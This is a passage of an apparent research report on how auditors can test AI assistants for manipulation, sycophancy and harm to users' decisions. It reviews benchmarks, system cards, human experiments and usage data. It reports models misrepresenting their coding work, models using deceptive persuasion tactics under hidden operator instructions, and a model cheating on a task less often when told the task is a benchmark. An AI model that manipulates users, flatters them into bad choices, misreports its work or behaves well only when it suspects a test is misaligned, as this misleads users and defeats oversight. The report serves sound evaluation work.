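Anthropic's models came last on value manipulation, with 25.1%, in a test whose simulated users cared more about odd things, such as palindromes, than about conventional benefits such as money. If a saver wanted an expensive fund because its name was a palindrome, an assistant that steered her towards a lower fee would lose points, though many savers would welcome that advice. Sturgeon and colleagues chose strange values partly so that the models' safety filters would not interfere, and they advise against treating the scores as a leaderboard. Auditors who use an existing benchmark should check which behaviours raise or lower each score.

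### Manipulation on request

Other tests instruct the model to persuade someone, which suits cases like the savings app, where the owner may have written the instructions. In *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) built PersuSafety, which has 472 unethical tasks and 100 ethically neutral ones. In one task, the model had to sell a retirement plan by overstating its future returns. GPT-4o played the customer for up to 15 turns. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then graded the use of 15 tactics, including false scarcity, guilt-tripping and deceptive information, from 0 (absent) to 2 (clearly present).

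Most of the eight models tested carried out many of the unethical tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused most of them but used unethical tactics heavily in those it accepted. Liu and colleagues conclude that refusing harmful tasks does not predict restraint in the tasks a model accepts. However, they graded each model only on the tasks it had accepted, which weakens the comparison because models that refused different tasks were graded on different sets of tasks.

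The models also used more manipulation when they knew the customer's weaknesses. On neutral tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score for manipulative emotional appeals rose from 1.29 to 1.77. But the persuader had the full list of unethical tactics in its instructions, along with a direction to choose among them according to the customer's vulnerabilities. The increase is therefore good evidence that a model will exploit a weakness when its operator asks, but little evidence of what it would do unprompted.

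*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, by Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), is the best comparison for newer models. They adapted nine published tests, including part of PersuSafety, and ran them on 15 models, among them Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They measured how similarly the tests ranked the models, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The average similarity was 0.25 across the eight tests that gave consistent results, and 0.00 among the five most advanced models.

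Refusals explain part of the disagreement. In one test, models had to write paragraphs supporting a false claim. GPT-5.6 Sol scored low because it corrected the claim in 64% of its paragraphs. When it did argue for the falsehood, it convinced the simulated reader 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across the models. An auditor should report refusals and successes separately, because a company's instructions might overcome a model's unwillingness to argue for a falsehood.

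A model's score on one task may also be a poor guide to its score on another. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026), the model that manipulated most in a debate manipulated least in a sales conversation, and the average correlation between rankings on five tasks was 0.055. The study compared only six models, so the individual correlations are imprecise, but Dementaviciute and colleagues found a similar pattern among manipulative tasks. An auditor of a savings assistant should therefore test it on selling funds.

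### Flattery and stubbornness

A test for sycophancy compares what an assistant tells users who face the same facts but hope for different answers. If it recommends whichever fund each user hopes to hear about, it is being sycophantic.

Developers could pass this test by making an assistant that never changes its mind, which would also be a fault. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that training against sycophancy can damage a model's ability to revise its views when it should. It cites SycoBench-600, Debu Sinha's 2026 benchmark, which measures both sycophancy and "correction selectivity", roughly whether an assistant accepts right corrections and resists wrong ones.

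For example, an auditor could run 200 conversations in which the assistant rightly recommends the cheap fund and the user objects without giving a reason. Suppose the assistant gives way in 60 of them, or 30%. In another 200, the assistant quotes an out-of-date fee, the user corrects it, and the assistant accepts the correction 180 times, or 90%. The gap of 60 percentage points is a simple measure of how selectively the assistant gives way. An assistant that always or never gives way would have a gap of zero.

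A current model shows signs of this trade-off. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralizing.

### What developers report

Developers publish some of their own results in system cards, the technical reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes long conversations with simulated users who try to draw the model into unsafe replies, including ones that encourage emotional reliance. The score is the share of the model's messages that comply with OpenAI's policies. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on emotional reliance, mental health and self-harm. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work on coding tasks more than four times as often as Astra. This comparison tests deception, but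 in a setting quite different from a conversation about what to buy.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the model's results on user wellbeing, political bias and harmful requests as broadly comparable to those of Claude Opus 5. In longer conversations, its handling of requests about influence operations got worse. Anthropic also measured how well a version with reduced safety training could plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. This version did better than Claude Opus 5 and slightly worse than Claude Mythos 5.1.

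Google DeepMind (2025) addressed a similar danger by adding a threshold to its safety framework for models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour substantially in high-stakes settings. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists harmful manipulation as one of four main areas of severe risk, and Google DeepMind (2026) says it has tested Gemini 3 Pro for such manipulation.

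Much of this work concerns customers who use a model to manipulate other people. In the saver's case, the assistant itself is influencing her. A model could stay below Google's threshold and still persuade thousands of people to choose slightly worse funds. The published results on sycophancy and emotional reliance are the closest to decision harm.

The tested system may also differ from the one people use. OpenAI ran its deception tests without the standard instructions that its products give the model, which are meant to reduce deception. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 handled some harmful requests better with the safety instructions used on its website. An app owner's instructions may also change a model's behaviour, possibly for the worse, so a system card can't substitute for a test of the finished app.

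### Comparing versions

These tests are most useful for comparing one version of an assistant with the next. An auditor can send both versions the same messages, grade the replies the same way and look for changes before anyone uses the new one. The tests don't require manipulating volunteers, and another auditor can repeat them.

Sturgeon and colleagues found such a change between Claude 3.5 models, which scored between 89% and 94% on maintaining social boundaries, and Claude 4 models, which scored between 12% and 24%. It is debatable whether the drop made the newer models worse for users, since some people want a chatbot companion, but a developer would want to know about it before release.

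In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. By October 2025, it had added a test set for emotional reliance, which it used to compare two versions of ChatGPT's default model.

### When the grader is wrong

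Even an accurate grader can give a misleading count when the technique is rare. Suppose the savings assistant invents a deadline in 2% of 10,000 test conversations, and the grader catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 5% of the others.

| | Conversations | Flagged by the grader |
|---|---|---|
| With a false deadline | 200 | 180 |
| Without one | 9,800 | 490 |
| Total | 10,000 | 670 |

The grader is right about 95% of all conversations, yet it reports a rate of 6.7%, more than three times the true one, and 73% of its flags are wrong. The auditor can correct for this:

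true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate) = (0.067 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02

To estimate the false-alarm and detection rates, people must label some conversations that the grader passed as well as some that it flagged.

A single accuracy figure is therefore not enough. Liu and colleagues report that their grader was 92.6% accurate, but the people who checked it could see its scores, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. The researchers had also told the grader to avoid missing any unethical tactic, which tends to increase false alarms.

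The human labels may be uncertain too. Sturgeon and colleagues asked 468 people to assess 900 replies and measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The o3 grader's agreement with the average human score was 0.583, while individual people's agreement with the average of the others was 0.320. The grader was closer to the consensus than a typical person was, but the consensus was weak. People would probably agree much more about whether an assistant invented a deadline, because they can look up the fund's terms. When possible, an auditor should prefer to test for narrow techniques that anyone can verify.

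Grading models may also favour models from the same company. Kran and colleagues found that the Gemini grader judged brand bias in Gemini models more leniently than the GPT and Claude graders did. Using several graders reveals such favouritism, and an auditor should not rely on a grader from the company being audited.

### Simulated users are not customers

Liu and colleagues gave their simulated customers personalities, and GPT-4o's persuasion scored 4.08 out of 5 against the "emotionally sensitive" customer but 2.76 against the "resilient" one. The researchers had instructed the first to give in to emotional demands and the second to resist manipulation, so the difference mostly shows that the model playing the customer followed its instructions.

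The choice of personality can change which model looks most persuasive. In one test, Dementaviciute and colleagues asked 15 models to persuade a simulated person to eat less meat. The models ranked in somewhat opposite orders for the two personalities tested, with a correlation of −0.30. Real savers differ from each other in more ways than two scripts can cover. They also check the fact sheet, get bored or ask a relative, which a simulated saver does only if someone has thought to include it.

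### Models that recognise a test

The European Commission's guidelines anticipate systems that behave well only during an evaluation, and a small recent experiment makes this concern more pressing. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude models a task with a tempting but improper shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when peralice added a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark. The rate for the earlier Claude Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it involved cheating on a task, not manipulating a user.

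Anthropic has looked for the same awareness inside its models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) writes that the company reports signs in 43% of audit transcripts that Claude Mythos 5.2 suspected a test and let this shape a substantive choice. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the suspicion changed the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, readers can't tell whether the published scores are too favourable, or by how much.

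An auditor could adapt peralice's method by holding the same savings conversations with and without a sentence announcing a test. If false deadlines become much rarer with the sentence, the assistant's good behaviour depends partly on being told about the test. If their frequency doesn't change, the assistant may still have recognised both versions as tests. Using messages that closely resemble those of real customers reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

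### What the transcripts can prove in law

Tests of output give stronger evidence of the forbidden technique than of the other conditions in Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act. If the savings assistant invents a deadline in 30% of conversations about the expensive fund and never in those about the cheap one, the auditor has good evidence of a deceptive technique that is not incidental. If the assistant invents deadlines for whichever fund earns the company more, that is also evidence of an objective of distorting behaviour.

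An assistant can score poorly without using a forbidden technique. For example, an assistant that fails to ask a clarifying question may give bad advice, but it has not manipulated or deceived anyone. The auditor should compare each item on the grader's list with the law's wording before counting it as evidence.

The same transcripts can't show that savers understood less, chose differently or lost money. When a simulated saver buys the expensive fund, no real person loses money, and in experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, counts of manipulative techniques did not reliably predict effects on real people. Test results can still help an auditor choose which version of an assistant and which suspected technique to try on volunteers.

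## Experiments on what assistants do to people's decisions

Researchers need experiments with people to find out whether a real saver would believe an invented deadline. In some experiments they secretly instruct the assistant to steer people, while in others the assistant behaves roughly as it would for any member of the public.

### Google DeepMind's nine studies

Akbulut and colleagues ran separate studies on public policy, finance and health in each of the United Kingdom, the United States and India. About a third of the 10,101 participants turned over static information cards. The rest chatted with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges. The researchers gave Gemini a side to argue for without telling the participants. In the "explicit steering" group, they also instructed it to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to guilt or fear. In the "non-explicit steering" group, they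 told it not to deceive anyone or invent information.

Before and after the conversation, participants in the finance studies divided an imaginary sum, such as $1,000, between a steady fund and a risky one. They could then ask to speak to a financial adviser and stake a bonus of about $1 on their chosen mix. In the policy studies, they could sign a petition and donate part of a $3 bonus. In the health studies, they compared two food supplements and could give up some of their bonus for a trial pack. The funds, charities and supplements were fictitious, and participants learned this at the end.

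The percentages below are calculated from the counts that Akbulut and colleagues published. A belief "strengthened" if someone who was neutral or already leaned towards the promoted view moved at least half of the remaining distance towards certainty. It "switched" if someone who leaned the other way crossed the midpoint.

| Outcome | Explicit steering | Non-explicit steering | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
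| Finance: belief strengthened | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Finance: belief switched | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 20% | 19% | 17% |
| Finance: staked bonus money | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Policy: belief strengthened | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Policy: belief switched | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Policy: signed a petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Policy: donated money | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Health: belief strengthened | 59% | 50% | 58% |
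| Health: belief switched | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 21% | 21% | 20% |
| Health: paid for a trial pack | 11% | 10% | 10% |

Gemini had its largest effects in finance, where it changed participants' beliefs much more than what they did with their money. Finance participants rated it about 3.5 out of 5 for giving a balanced view, although it argued for one fund throughout. In health, the non-explicit version strengthened beliefs less often than the cards did. Participants found Gemini more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health than on the other subjects. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's safety training may have kept it close to its script.

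The ranking of the topics also depends on the cards. Under explicit steering, 59% of people strengthened their belief when the topic was health and 49% when it was finance. With the cards alone, the figures were 58% and 17%, so the odds ratio comparing steering with the cards is 1.04 for health and 4.76 for finance. The health cards carried reviews from an invented focus group, while the finance cards carried analysts' arguments. With more persuasive finance cards, Gemini would have looked much less influential.

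Results also varied by country, with Indian participants differing significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. On policy and health, Indian participants strengthened their beliefs less often than the others but committed money more often. An auditor therefore can't use belief change in one country to predict whether people in another will commit money.

### More manipulation with little more influence

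A grading model found at least one manipulative technique in 30.3% of Gemini's policy replies under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering. Yet the two versions differed significantly on only three of the twelve outcomes in the table: strengthened beliefs in finance and both belief outcomes in health. None of the three was in policy, the only subject for which the researchers counted techniques in the experiments.

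The counts are approximate because the grading model was 94.8% accurate on clear examples but only 57.3% accurate on difficult ones. When Akbulut and colleagues ran the policy conversations with simulated participants, the share of manipulative replies roughly doubled, to 64.5% and 22.3%. An auditor who relied on simulated users would have overestimated how often real people encountered these techniques.

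Participants were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it blamed an outside group or cast doubt on other sources of information. No technique was significantly correlated with what participants did afterwards. These findings are only correlations, because Gemini chose when to use each technique. It may, for example, have appealed to guilt mainly when participants were already resisting.

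Akbulut and colleagues call their measure of outcomes "persuasive efficacy" because it counts everyone who changed their mind, for whatever reason. Someone who asks how the steady fund did in bad years and changes her mind after an accurate answer counts the same as someone who gives in to fear. The researchers think the chance to ask questions may partly explain the strong results in finance, where the material was technical.

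Comparing the two steered versions comes closer to isolating the effect of manipulation. In finance, 17% of people strengthened their belief after reading cards, 42% after talking to the version told not to deceive, and 49% after talking to the version told to manipulate. So a conversation with a one-sided assistant added about 25 percentage points, and the instruction to manipulate added about seven more. This split is rough, because the version told not to deceive sometimes manipulated people anyway, at least in conversations about policy.

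One fund offered steadier returns and the other a chance of larger gains. Either could suit a sensible investor, so the participants did not clearly choose badly. The studies give good evidence that an assistant can cause people to make decisions they would not otherwise have made, which is one condition of the prohibition in Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act. They do not show that Gemini impaired anyone's ability to decide, or that anyone would have lost money.

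### Steering people towards bad options

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people either three shopping decisions or three emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each had one good option and three harmful ones. In the shopping decisions, one of the harmful products cost little at first but required a subscription that would eventually exceed the buyer's budget.

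Participants rated the options, talked to one of three assistants running on GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. The first, a neutral assistant, had instructions to serve the user. The second had a hidden goal of promoting one of the harmful options, and the third had the same goal plus a list of manipulation tactics from psychology. All three had the participant's scores on a short personality test.

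When the assistant had only the hidden goal, participants switched to a harmful option in 61.4% of the shopping decisions, compared with 28.3% with the neutral assistant. The paper's abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8% instead, so the gap is either 33 or 27 percentage points, large either way. For the emotional problems, the rates were 42.3% with the hidden goal and 12.8% with the neutral assistant. Adding the list of tactics did not significantly change how often people switched. This fits Google DeepMind's results, in which the assistant's goal mattered more than the instruction to manipulate.

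The comparison with a neutral assistant can't show whether people would have done better with no assistant. People using the neutral assistant switched to the good product in 31.7% of shopping decisions and to a harmful one nearly as often. The study was also small, with about 39 people in each group, and the purchases were imaginary.

Most participants did not seem to notice the manipulation. Of those who made shopping decisions with a manipulative assistant, 79% to 87% described it as helpful. Unprompted, 13% mentioned signs of a hidden motive when the assistant had only the goal, and 29% when it also had the tactics. The tactics seem to have made the manipulation easier to notice but no more effective.

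### Sponsored products in a chat

An assistant can also steer people without recommending anything bad. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose between two products after talking to a shopping assistant that ran on GPT-4. The assistant subtly favoured one product and had instructions not to lie. The researchers varied which product it favoured and found that switching the favoured product would change the choice of about 36% of participants.

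The experiment had no group with an impartial assistant, so the 36% is the difference between groups steered in opposite directions. If the steering was equally strong in both directions, it changed the choices of about 18% of people in each group, compared with an impartial assistant. About 39% of participants did not notice the steering. Those who did were influenced somewhat less, but still significantly.

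The purchases in that experiment were hypothetical. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports a more realistic test, in which 2,012 regular e-book readers picked one book from a catalogue of 5,495 titles and expected to receive it. The researchers randomly labelled one in five of the displayed books "sponsored", so someone who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Participants used either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

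| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

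The last column gives the average share of the books people named as promoted that were actually promoted. People who noticed no bias were counted as zero. The five models did not differ significantly.

People's choices changed little when a chatbot simply replaced the search page, but changed a lot when the chatbot was told to persuade them. An auditor would therefore want to see an operator's hidden instructions. Hiding the persuasion weakened it, but people still chose sponsored books about twice as often as chance would predict, and few could say which books the chatbot had promoted.

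The chatbots rarely made things up, and did so only three percentage points more often when describing sponsored books than other books. They praised the sponsored books warmly, but attached warnings to the others and often described them flatly. Sponsored books sold best in conversations with many such warnings and flat descriptions. This is only a correlation, since each model chose its own tactics, but it suggests that auditors should look for these tactics. For example, a savings assistant could steer people away from a cheap fund by describing it in one dull, accurate sentence.

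It is less clear that the readers chose worse books. The researchers had picked the sponsored books at random, so on average these books should have suited people as well as the others. When offered $1 in place of their book, between 30% and 39% of people in each group kept the book, with no significant differences between groups. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, that share fell by about five percentage points in the three groups that had used a persuasive chatbot, and by about one point in the group that had used the search page. So about one in seven of the persuasive-chatbot users who had kept their book changed their minds, which is some evidence of regret.

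### Facts, labels and hidden instructions

In politics, too, persuasion seems to work mainly through information, according to two large sets of trials from 2025 that Akbulut and colleagues summarise. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the amount of factual content in a chatbot's replies did more to persuade people than personalising the replies or using a larger model. Lin and colleagues found that chatbots persuaded voters in the United States, Canada and Poland by presenting relevant facts and evidence.

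This makes it harder to judge persuasion by its size. A large change of opinion may mean that people learned something they needed to know, or that the assistant gave them only the facts that favoured one side. The auditor has to examine which facts the assistant selected as well as how much people's opinions changed.

An obvious remedy is to warn people. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has required companies to inform people that they are talking to an AI system. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested such a notice on 1,500 British adults the week before the requirement took effect. Each person discussed one of 60 policy issues with a chatbot running on GPT-5.6 Terra. The chatbot's instructions, the most effective from the trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, told it to persuade people with facts and conceal that aim.

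| What participants saw | Average shift towards the policy, on a scale of 0 to 100 |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 points |
| A notice that the chatbot was AI | 13.1 points |
| The same notice plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The AI notice had practically no effect, probably because 98% to 99% of participants in every group knew they had talked to a chatbot. Krook doubted whether telling users they are talking to an AI helps, and this result confirms that doubt, at least for politics. Showing people the chatbot's aim and instructions halved the shift. An auditor should give a company little credit for an AI notice if its assistant is secretly promoting something.

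The 12.6 points are not a good estimate of the effect of a typical political conversation, because the researchers chose issues on which earlier participants had been easy to persuade and had no control group without a chat. The comparison between the notices is more reliable because the chatbot was identical in all three groups.

Salvi and colleagues got a less encouraging result when they warned people that the chatbot would promote some books and labelled those books. The share who chose a promoted book fell only from 61.2% to 55.5%, which is not a statistically significant drop. The published margins of error are consistent with anything from a fall of about 12 percentage points to a rise of about one, so the labels may have helped somewhat. The comparison is also weakened because the researchers tested the labels about two weeks later, on a separately recruited group.

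The warnings also differed in content. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr quoted the chatbot's actual instructions, including the order to hide its aim, whereas "Sponsored" describes only the product, not how the chatbot will argue for it. People may also care less about being steered towards a novel than towards a political opinion. Nobody has yet shown that savers would react like the voters. Even in the political experiment, half of the shift remained after people had read the instructions, and the effect of such a notice may fade as people get used to it.

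### Does ordinary flattery make decisions worse?

The assistants described so far all had an aim that their users didn't share, but sycophancy can influence people without such an aim. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied the effect of sycophancy on personal conflicts in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States.

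In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had judged the person in the wrong, but GPT-4o had taken that person's side. Participants read either a reply that approved of the behaviour or one that agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. The approving chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do.

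After eight exchanges about a real conflict, people who talked to the approving chatbot felt more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. Replies that approved of the user were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

The other chatbot criticised people, so part of the difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral version because people often took "neutral" replies as approval. In the real conflicts, nobody knew who was at fault, so some users may have been right to feel that they had done nothing wrong.

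Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, included a group with no chatbot and found a much more reassuring result. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, including investing, forecasting the stock market and sharing money with a stranger. Before each decision, people said which way they were leaning. They then decided either alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

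If flattery pushes people further in the direction they already favour, those who lean in opposite directions should end up further apart. Suppose savers who lean towards the expensive fund would put 70% of their money in it, and those who lean towards the cheap fund would put 20% in the expensive one. A chatbot that agreed with everyone should widen this gap of 50 percentage points.

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet it narrowed the gap between people by 0.22 standard deviations on average. The narrowing was at least marginally significant in 10 of the 30 decisions, and a widening was in only one. The more sycophantic version narrowed the gap less, but did not widen it compared with no chatbot. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82.3% had expected the ordinary chatbot to widen the gap.

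A narrower gap is not always an improvement, since people who want different things should often choose differently. But when a decision had a correct answer, people who used the ordinary chatbot were also more accurate, by 0.12 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann think that users learned from the chatbot and took its flattery into account. People's choices came closer together when the chatbot stated more facts and gave a larger share of opposing arguments.

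The two sets of experiments are compatible if flattery does the most harm when it replaces information. The approving replies in the study by Cheng and colleagues tended to leave out the other person's perspective, which the user most needed to hear. Ross and colleagues' experiment on financial misconceptions fits this explanation, because people became more convinced of a mistaken belief when GPT-4o discussed it under instructions not to correct it. In the economic decisions, the chatbot flattered people but still gave them useful information.

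The choice of cases also matters. Cheng and colleagues built their imagined disputes from posts on which GPT-4o had disagreed with the forum, so they studied situations where flattery was already likely to mislead. Conlon and Schwardmann took all 30 of their decisions from an earlier research project, whether or not flattery seemed likely to mislead. Their average is a better measure of the typical effect on economic choices, but it could hide serious errors in a few situations. An auditor should test the situations in which users are most likely to be wrong and to want agreement, such as that of the saver who arrives with a colleague's bad tip.

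The experiments also differ on whether users like flattery. Cheng and colleagues compared flattery with criticism, and their participants rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were more willing to return for advice. Conlon and Schwardmann compared the extra-sycophantic chatbot with the ordinary one, which was moderately flattering, and found that people considered the extra-sycophantic one less useful and less enjoyable. These results can both be true because the comparisons were different, and users may like about as much flattery as they already get.

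### Following wrong advice

An assistant that neither flatters nor steers can still be wrong. *AI Knows Best?*, a 2025 study of tutoring decisions, compared people who saw wrong AI suggestions with a control group that answered the same questions without AI. Those who saw the wrong suggestions made significantly more errors. When the wrong suggestion came without an explanation, tutors erred on 66% of the questions and people recruited online on 75.5%.

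The comparison with the control group shows that the wrong suggestions caused some of the errors. The tutors did better than the online recruits in that comparison, so expertise seems to have helped, but it did not prevent most of the errors.

Assistants can also improve experts' accuracy on average while sometimes leading them to abandon a correct answer. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports an experiment with 46 physicians, whose accuracy rose from 70.8% unaided to 82.6% with a language model's help. But when physicians had the right answer and the model gave a wrong one, they kept their answer only 64.6% of the time. With so few physicians, the true figure could be anywhere from about 51% to 78%.

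Citations had a large and mixed effect. Physicians judged whether each source that came with the model's answer supported it. Their use of the advice differed sharply depending on that judgement:

| Situation | No supporting source | Supporting source |
|---|---|---|
| Physician was wrong and adopted the model's correct answer | 34% | 77% |
| Physician was right and resisted the model's wrong answer | 92% | 35% |

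The researchers did not assign supporting sources at random, so a wrong answer with a convincing citation may have been harder to recognise as wrong even without the citation. Still, the figures are a reason not to treat citations as a simple safeguard. If the savings assistant linked its outdated fee to an old fact sheet, the saver might be less likely to check the current one.

People can learn to trust an unreliable assistant less when they find out how often it is wrong. In an experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants learned the correct answer after each question, and within a few rounds they adjusted their reliance to the model's accuracy. They seemed to learn more from this feedback than from the quality of the advice, since correct advice was no more persuasive than incorrect advice. The researchers point out that such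 feedback may be rare outside an experiment.

### What researchers can't do to volunteers

Random assignment lets researchers conclude that an assistant caused a difference in people's choices. It is much less useful for showing serious harm, because researchers can't ethically inflict such harm on volunteers.

The people most at risk are often missing from these experiments too. Sabour and colleagues excluded anyone who reported a mental or physical health condition. This protected the volunteers, but it removed some of the people Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act is meant to protect. Among the remaining participants, those with lower self-esteem were somewhat more likely to move towards a harmful product. This is weak evidence, because the researchers examined many traits, but it suggests that results from healthy volunteers may understate the danger to others.

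Laboratory conditions can also exaggerate an effect. Salvi and colleagues asked their readers not to look up the books elsewhere, and Akbulut and colleagues did not let participants leave the browser window. A saver with €10,000 at stake could read the fact sheet or call a relative. But she might also trust an assistant she has used for months more than a volunteer trusts an unfamiliar chatbot. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, warns that the behaviour in Google DeepMind's studies does not necessarily predict what happens in the real world. The company is looking for ethical ways to study higher-stakes conversations, such as ones about deeply held beliefs.

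Slow effects are even harder to measure. The experiments on steering and flattery measured people soon after a conversation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite earlier studies in which one conversation with a chatbot still affected people's views weeks later, but this does not show what happens when someone talks to an assistant every day. Repeated use could build trust and strengthen the influence, or it could teach people to be sceptical. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings after talking to the chatbot. However, frequent users may differ from others in many ways, so this does not show that experience protects people.

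Researchers could study slow and costly harm more ethically by removing a suspected fault from an existing product. If an auditor suspected that a savings assistant was flattering customers into bad choices, the company that owns it could give a random half of them a version that flattered less and stated every fee. After six months, the auditor could compare where the two groups had put their money. Nobody would receive a worse assistant than before, and the choices would involve real savings. The company would need to end the trial early if the old version proved clearly harmful, and an outside auditor would need the company's consent to run it.

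## Records of assistants in everyday use

Companies that run AI assistants hold records of conversations that no researcher could ethically stage, including conversations with people in crisis and people who have talked to an assistant for months. Outsiders can test live products, collect transcripts from users who feel harmed, and read court papers and surveys. Most of this evidence lacks a comparison group, so it is better for establishing what happened in conversations than for establishing what the assistant caused.

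### 1.5 million conversations with Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment", a concept close to decision harm, in which an assistant leads someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

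A transcript rarely reveals what someone truly values, so the researchers measured potential: whether a conversation was of a kind that could disempower the user. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. To protect privacy, the researchers worked from summaries of groups of similar conversations. Anthropic published these approximate rates:

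| Potential for | What counts as severe | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | The assistant confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Borrowed value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to the assistant | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions against the user's values | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

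Severe cases were rare, but an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 daily at the rate for false beliefs.

The results varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential (a chart in Anthropic's summary shows about 9.5% for relationships), compared with about 5% for health and under 1% for software. The rate for business and finance was only about 1.2%, but this doesn't show that the financial advice was sound. A grader that reads only the conversation can't detect that a quoted fee is out of date or that an app's owner earns more from one fund, so it could rate the savings assistant's worst conversations as harmless.

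Users usually asked for the judgments and scripts that Claude gave them, with questions such as "am I wrong?" or "what should I say?" Claude distorted beliefs mostly by agreeing too emphatically, for example with people who thought that relatives or intelligence services were watching them, and it seldom invented facts. The most common risk to people's actions came from complete scripts, such as messages to a partner that users seemed to send unchanged. An auditor would have trouble bringing many of these cases under Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, because writing a message that a user requested is not obviously a manipulative or deceptive technique.

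The researchers also looked for signs that users had acted. False beliefs appeared to have taken hold in 0.048% of conversations, and users appeared to have acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some people sent a message Claude had drafted, then came back to write "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues think the true rates are higher, since people who regret following advice may never return to mention it.

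That is plausible, but grading errors could push the figures the other way. Claude Opus checked for signs of action only in conversations it had already rated moderate or severe, which for false beliefs was about 1 in 200. If it wrongly found such signs in a tenth of those, the errors alone would explain the whole 0.048%. The published check on the grader is also lenient. It found that more than 95% of the grader's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so a grader that always answered "mild" would meet that standard on every conversation except the severe ones. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

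### The most misled users may be the most satisfied

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that Claude's users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, those with moderate or severe potential received more approval than average. Approval fell below average when users seemed to have acted on Claude's scripts or moral verdicts, often with regret. But it stayed above average when they had adopted a false belief and seemed to have acted on it. An auditor therefore can't treat satisfaction as evidence of good advice. For example, the saver whose assistant called her expensive fund a thoughtful choice would probably have given the conversation a thumbs up.

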